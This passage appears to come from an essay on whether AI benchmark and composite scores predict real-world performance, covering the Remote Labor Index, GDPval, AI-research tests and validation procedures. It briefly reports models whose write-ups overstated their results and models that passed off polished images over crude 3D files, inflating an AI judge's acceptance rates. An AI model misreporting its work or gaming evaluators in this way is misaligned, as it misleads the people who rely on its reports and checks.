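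The second row is undecided because 200 memos are too few. Two defects in 200 memos is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.11%. In the ordinary searches, review reduced the number of defective memos by 97% for termination clauses and by 65% for notice periods, so the firm could not have used one catch rate for both.

This study can justify using the tool for termination clauses, but it doesn't show that the benchmark predicts deployed performance. The firm tested only one system, and a single benchmark score can't explain why some memos failed and others didn't. To test the benchmark, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests and see whether the higher-scoring ones left fewer defects in the memos.

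Specialists in educational testing could object that this is nothing new. Michael Kane's theory of validity already requires evidence for every step from a test score to its use, and Kane warned that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds accepts that Kane's theory has room for all of this, but replies that the weakest-link rule assumes the steps form a chain. With AI this is often in doubt, because developers, outside evaluators and customers each study a different part, and someone else combines the results later.

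The reply gives a convincing reason to have a checklist, but we don't know whether the checklist leads to better decisions. Reynolds proposes testing this by comparing evaluators who use it with evaluators who don't.

### Stable averages

Averaging can hide differences between the items of a single test as well as between components. Suppose evaluators score a model on 100 items, then add irrelevant text to each item and score the model again. Reynolds describes three results that leave the average unchanged.

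| | Change in each item's score | Average change | Average size of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | None | 0 | 0 |
| Second case | 50 items rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Third case | None, but ten items go badly wrong both times | 0 | 0 |

Only the first case is reassuring. In the second, the model has become unreliable on half the items. In the third, its results never change and it fails the same ten items every time, so even a measure of how much the results vary on each item would miss the problem.

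The second case resembles real data. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which Reynolds cites, added irrelevant text to benchmark items in 32 comparisons, each testing one model on one benchmark. The average score changed by a median of 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual items changed by a median of 6.8 points.

Reynolds also simulated the third case, with a true loss of 0.80 on the worst tenth of the items and no true change. The item-level results gave estimates of 0.79 for the loss and 0.001 for the change. Item-level records can therefore separate cases that look the same in the average, although a simulation can't show how common such cases are. If the billing model's planning score stays at 75% after an update, the company still needs those records to check whether the model now fails on every invoice with a discount.

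### Freelance projects from start to finish

An end-to-end test avoids most of the need to combine component scores. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a test made of 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The projects took the original freelancers 29 hours on average. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

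| | Best system | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Mazeika contrasted the first result with AI's rapid progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A year later, the best score was more than 16 times as high.

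The rise reflects better test conditions as well as better models. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the systems tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it met that agent's standards. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50. But better conditions alone did little at first, since Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first systems and still scored only about 4%.

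### Did benchmark indices foresee the rise?

Indices of general capability did not predict these scores, and in 2025 they hardly could have. To convert an index into a share of freelance projects, analysts need models with clearly different results on both, and the project scores were too close together. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that, at launch, Manus scored 2.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.1% and GPT-5 1.7%, which correspond to six, five and four projects.

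Ho and colleagues forecast their own index, which had been rising by 0.55 units a year. They converted it into time horizons and projected that by October 2028 models would complete tasks that take a person about 17 weeks. This conversion doesn't work for freelance projects, where the Center for AI Safety found that systems did no worse on those that had taken people longer. The systems could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

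The early scores were also a poor guide. Extrapolating from the October 2025 and February 2026 results gives about 8% for November with a straight line and about 14% with a logistic curve. Both are far below 41%, but the two early results differ by only four projects, so no curve fitted to them would be very reliable.

People who used their judgement came closer. In early 2026, traders in a small play-money market, Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, put the median forecast for the end of the year at about 30%, with roughly a one in three chance of 40% or more. This is only one market on one question, so its accuracy could be luck. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews an earlier survey, in which forecasters were about right on benchmark scores for 2025 but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

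### Did they foresee the ranking?

The early systems could hardly be ranked by deployed performance, so there was little for component scores to predict. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on Epoch's index but completed three projects to GPT-5.2's six. With so few successes, the reversal may be due to chance.

The November results are more informative. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores for four models on the Remote Labor Index and nine other benchmarks, which cover coding, business workflows, scientific research, computer use, robotics, office work, reasoning and reading charts. The first column of figures is a plain average of the nine other scores.

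| | Average of nine benchmarks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 68% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 17.9% |

The average puts all four models in the right order, which only three of the nine individual benchmarks do. This is still weak evidence, because four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, Anthropic chose which benchmarks to publish, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only about one project apart. The average also isn't a forecast, because all the scores were published together.

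The average is much less useful for judging how large the differences are. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by nine points on the benchmarks but by 20 on freelance projects. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by eight points on the benchmarks but by about three on the projects. A buyer who knew only the benchmarks would have picked the best model for this work, but would not have known that it would complete almost twice as many projects as the next one.

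### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval also tests whole tasks, but its results are very different. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quotation for a medical equipment manufacturer, come from 44 occupations. Experts devised the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and give no credit for partial steps.

Even two end-to-end tests of paid work can give opposite impressions of the same model. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied on 74% of GDPval tasks, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Most GDPval tasks require research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects mostly require images, video or 3D models, which AI systems were weak at producing at the time.

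Neither test covers a whole job. In both, the AI receives complete instructions, works alone and hands in one result. It doesn't have to ask the client what they meant, search through a messy company archive or respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if AI scores high, people will delegate more tasks and spend more time checking, but won't necessarily lose their whole job to it. No project on the Remote Labor Index resembles work on a billing fault, so for the insurance company both tests are still benchmarks, though more realistic ones.

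Cheaper tests can predict part of the GDPval results. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which language models write questions for particular occupations and judge the answers. These tests predicted GDPval scores within occupations better than general capability benchmarks did. Their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, while GDPval's cost an estimated $500,000 or more.

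This supports choosing components that resemble the work, but the benefit for a buyer may be small because the same model was usually best. Wan and colleagues also used real users' questions to build 143 tests of separate work activities. Of these tests, 37 had a clear winner, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b won 35 of those. In Prunty and colleagues' job scores, one model also ranked first for every kind of work.

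### AI research as a test case

Unlike the insurance company, which can describe a correct repair before work starts, researchers often can't describe a good result in advance. This makes AI research a useful place to compare success at defined tasks with success at a whole job.

Models do well when someone has already defined the target. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as researchers at Anthropic and reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

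Agents did worse on more open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. An evaluator who scored only the engineering would have expected a better outcome.

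In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so a company that relied on the write-ups alone would have been misled. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. Their results can't measure their ability to invent such a method because they already knew of the human one.

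A possible missing component is judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) built a test of this, TASTE, in which models choose the better of two safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model's advantage over chance was little more than a third of the humans' advantage.

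In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, a score has a margin of error of about ten points, so these results don't prove that judgement has become worse, but they provide no evidence that it has improved along with coding and mathematics. Similarly, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

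These studies are consistent with a bottleneck but don't prove there is one. Nobody has measured engineering and judgement separately across a group of models and tested whether the two scores together predict which models produce research that experts accept. TASTE could also be a poor measure of the judgement that matters, since experts often disagree about proposals. A fall in the TASTE score would be a weak reason to expect worse research until someone runs that test.

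### A procedure for testing a composite score

The insurance company could run such a comparison for billing, perhaps together with other insurers. It should first define the outcome, for example the share of billing faults that a system repairs within a week, with no wrong invoice in the following three months. "Good at billing" is too vague, because people could decide afterwards what counts as good. The company should also name any failure that no success can offset, as the law firm did with citations that can't be found.

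It should then settle the formula, including the weights, the treatment of zeros and the test settings, before anyone sees the repairs. A useless formula has a one in 24 chance of ranking four models correctly. If an analyst tries 24 unrelated useless formulas, there is a 64% chance that at least one ranks them correctly. The average of nine benchmarks above may have succeeded by chance in this way, because anyone can calculate it after seeing the answer. The company may fit its weights to past repairs, but it must then test the formula on other repairs.

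A formula for combining component scores also has to predict better than a simpler one. In *Beyond headcount and human capital*, Shin (2026) multiplies a country's population by its human capital and by a factor for how ready it is to use AI, with a rule that was not fitted to economic output. Population and human capital alone explain 84.9% of the variation in output among 144 countries, and the full score explains 88.2%. When Shin predicted each country from the others, the AI factor reduced the typical error by 11%, which is a better measure of what it adds.

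For AI models, sensible baselines include the release date, the price, a general index and the best single benchmark. Carroll and Kenkel exposed the weakness of the national capability index by comparing it with a baseline. Using a benchmark can even give worse predictions than using no information about the model. When Ho and colleagues used SWE-Bench Verified alone to predict time horizons, the R² on held-back models was negative, so predicting the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate.

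The next step is to test the formula on new systems and new tasks. Even with 20 systems, a measured correlation of 0.5 between scores and repair quality could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Several versions of one model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, so the company should hold back whole model families when it fits the formula. It should also hold back whole kinds of billing fault, because even demand levels, which predicted success on single test items well, were less accurate on new benchmarks.

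Finally, the company has to repeat the test as models change. The Center for AI Safety learned this when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It calibrated the AI judge on four earlier systems, whose work human judges had accepted 3.3% of the time, but the AI judge then accepted far too much of the work from two newer models.

| | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
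|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The newer models' mistakes were harder to see. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge had to open and inspect the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the systems almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so its validation continued to hold for rankings after it had stopped holding for absolute scores.

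As Reynolds points out, evaluators need to recheck only the inferences that an update affects, and they can often reuse the task definitions and scoring rules when they repeat a test. If the company replaces its model but keeps its billing system, staff and review procedure, it mainly needs a new set of repairs.

Validation can also give a wrong answer because of how researchers measured the outcome. The Global Health Security Index, a composite score of how well countries are prepared for epidemics, came out in 2019, a few months before COVID-19, and ranked the United States first. Early studies found that countries with higher scores had more reported deaths from COVID-19, which suggested that the index was misleading. But those countries also tended to have older populations and to count their deaths more completely.

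Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, adjusted for age and used estimates of all excess deaths during the pandemic. The relationship reversed, and countries with higher scores had lower mortality. This result did not hold with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*.

The insurers could make the same mistake. A company with good records will find more of its AI system's wrong invoices than a company that waits for customers to complain. If the companies with good records also buy the highest-scoring models, those models will seem to make more errors. Before they compare the systems, the insurers should have the same people check a random sample of invoices from each company.
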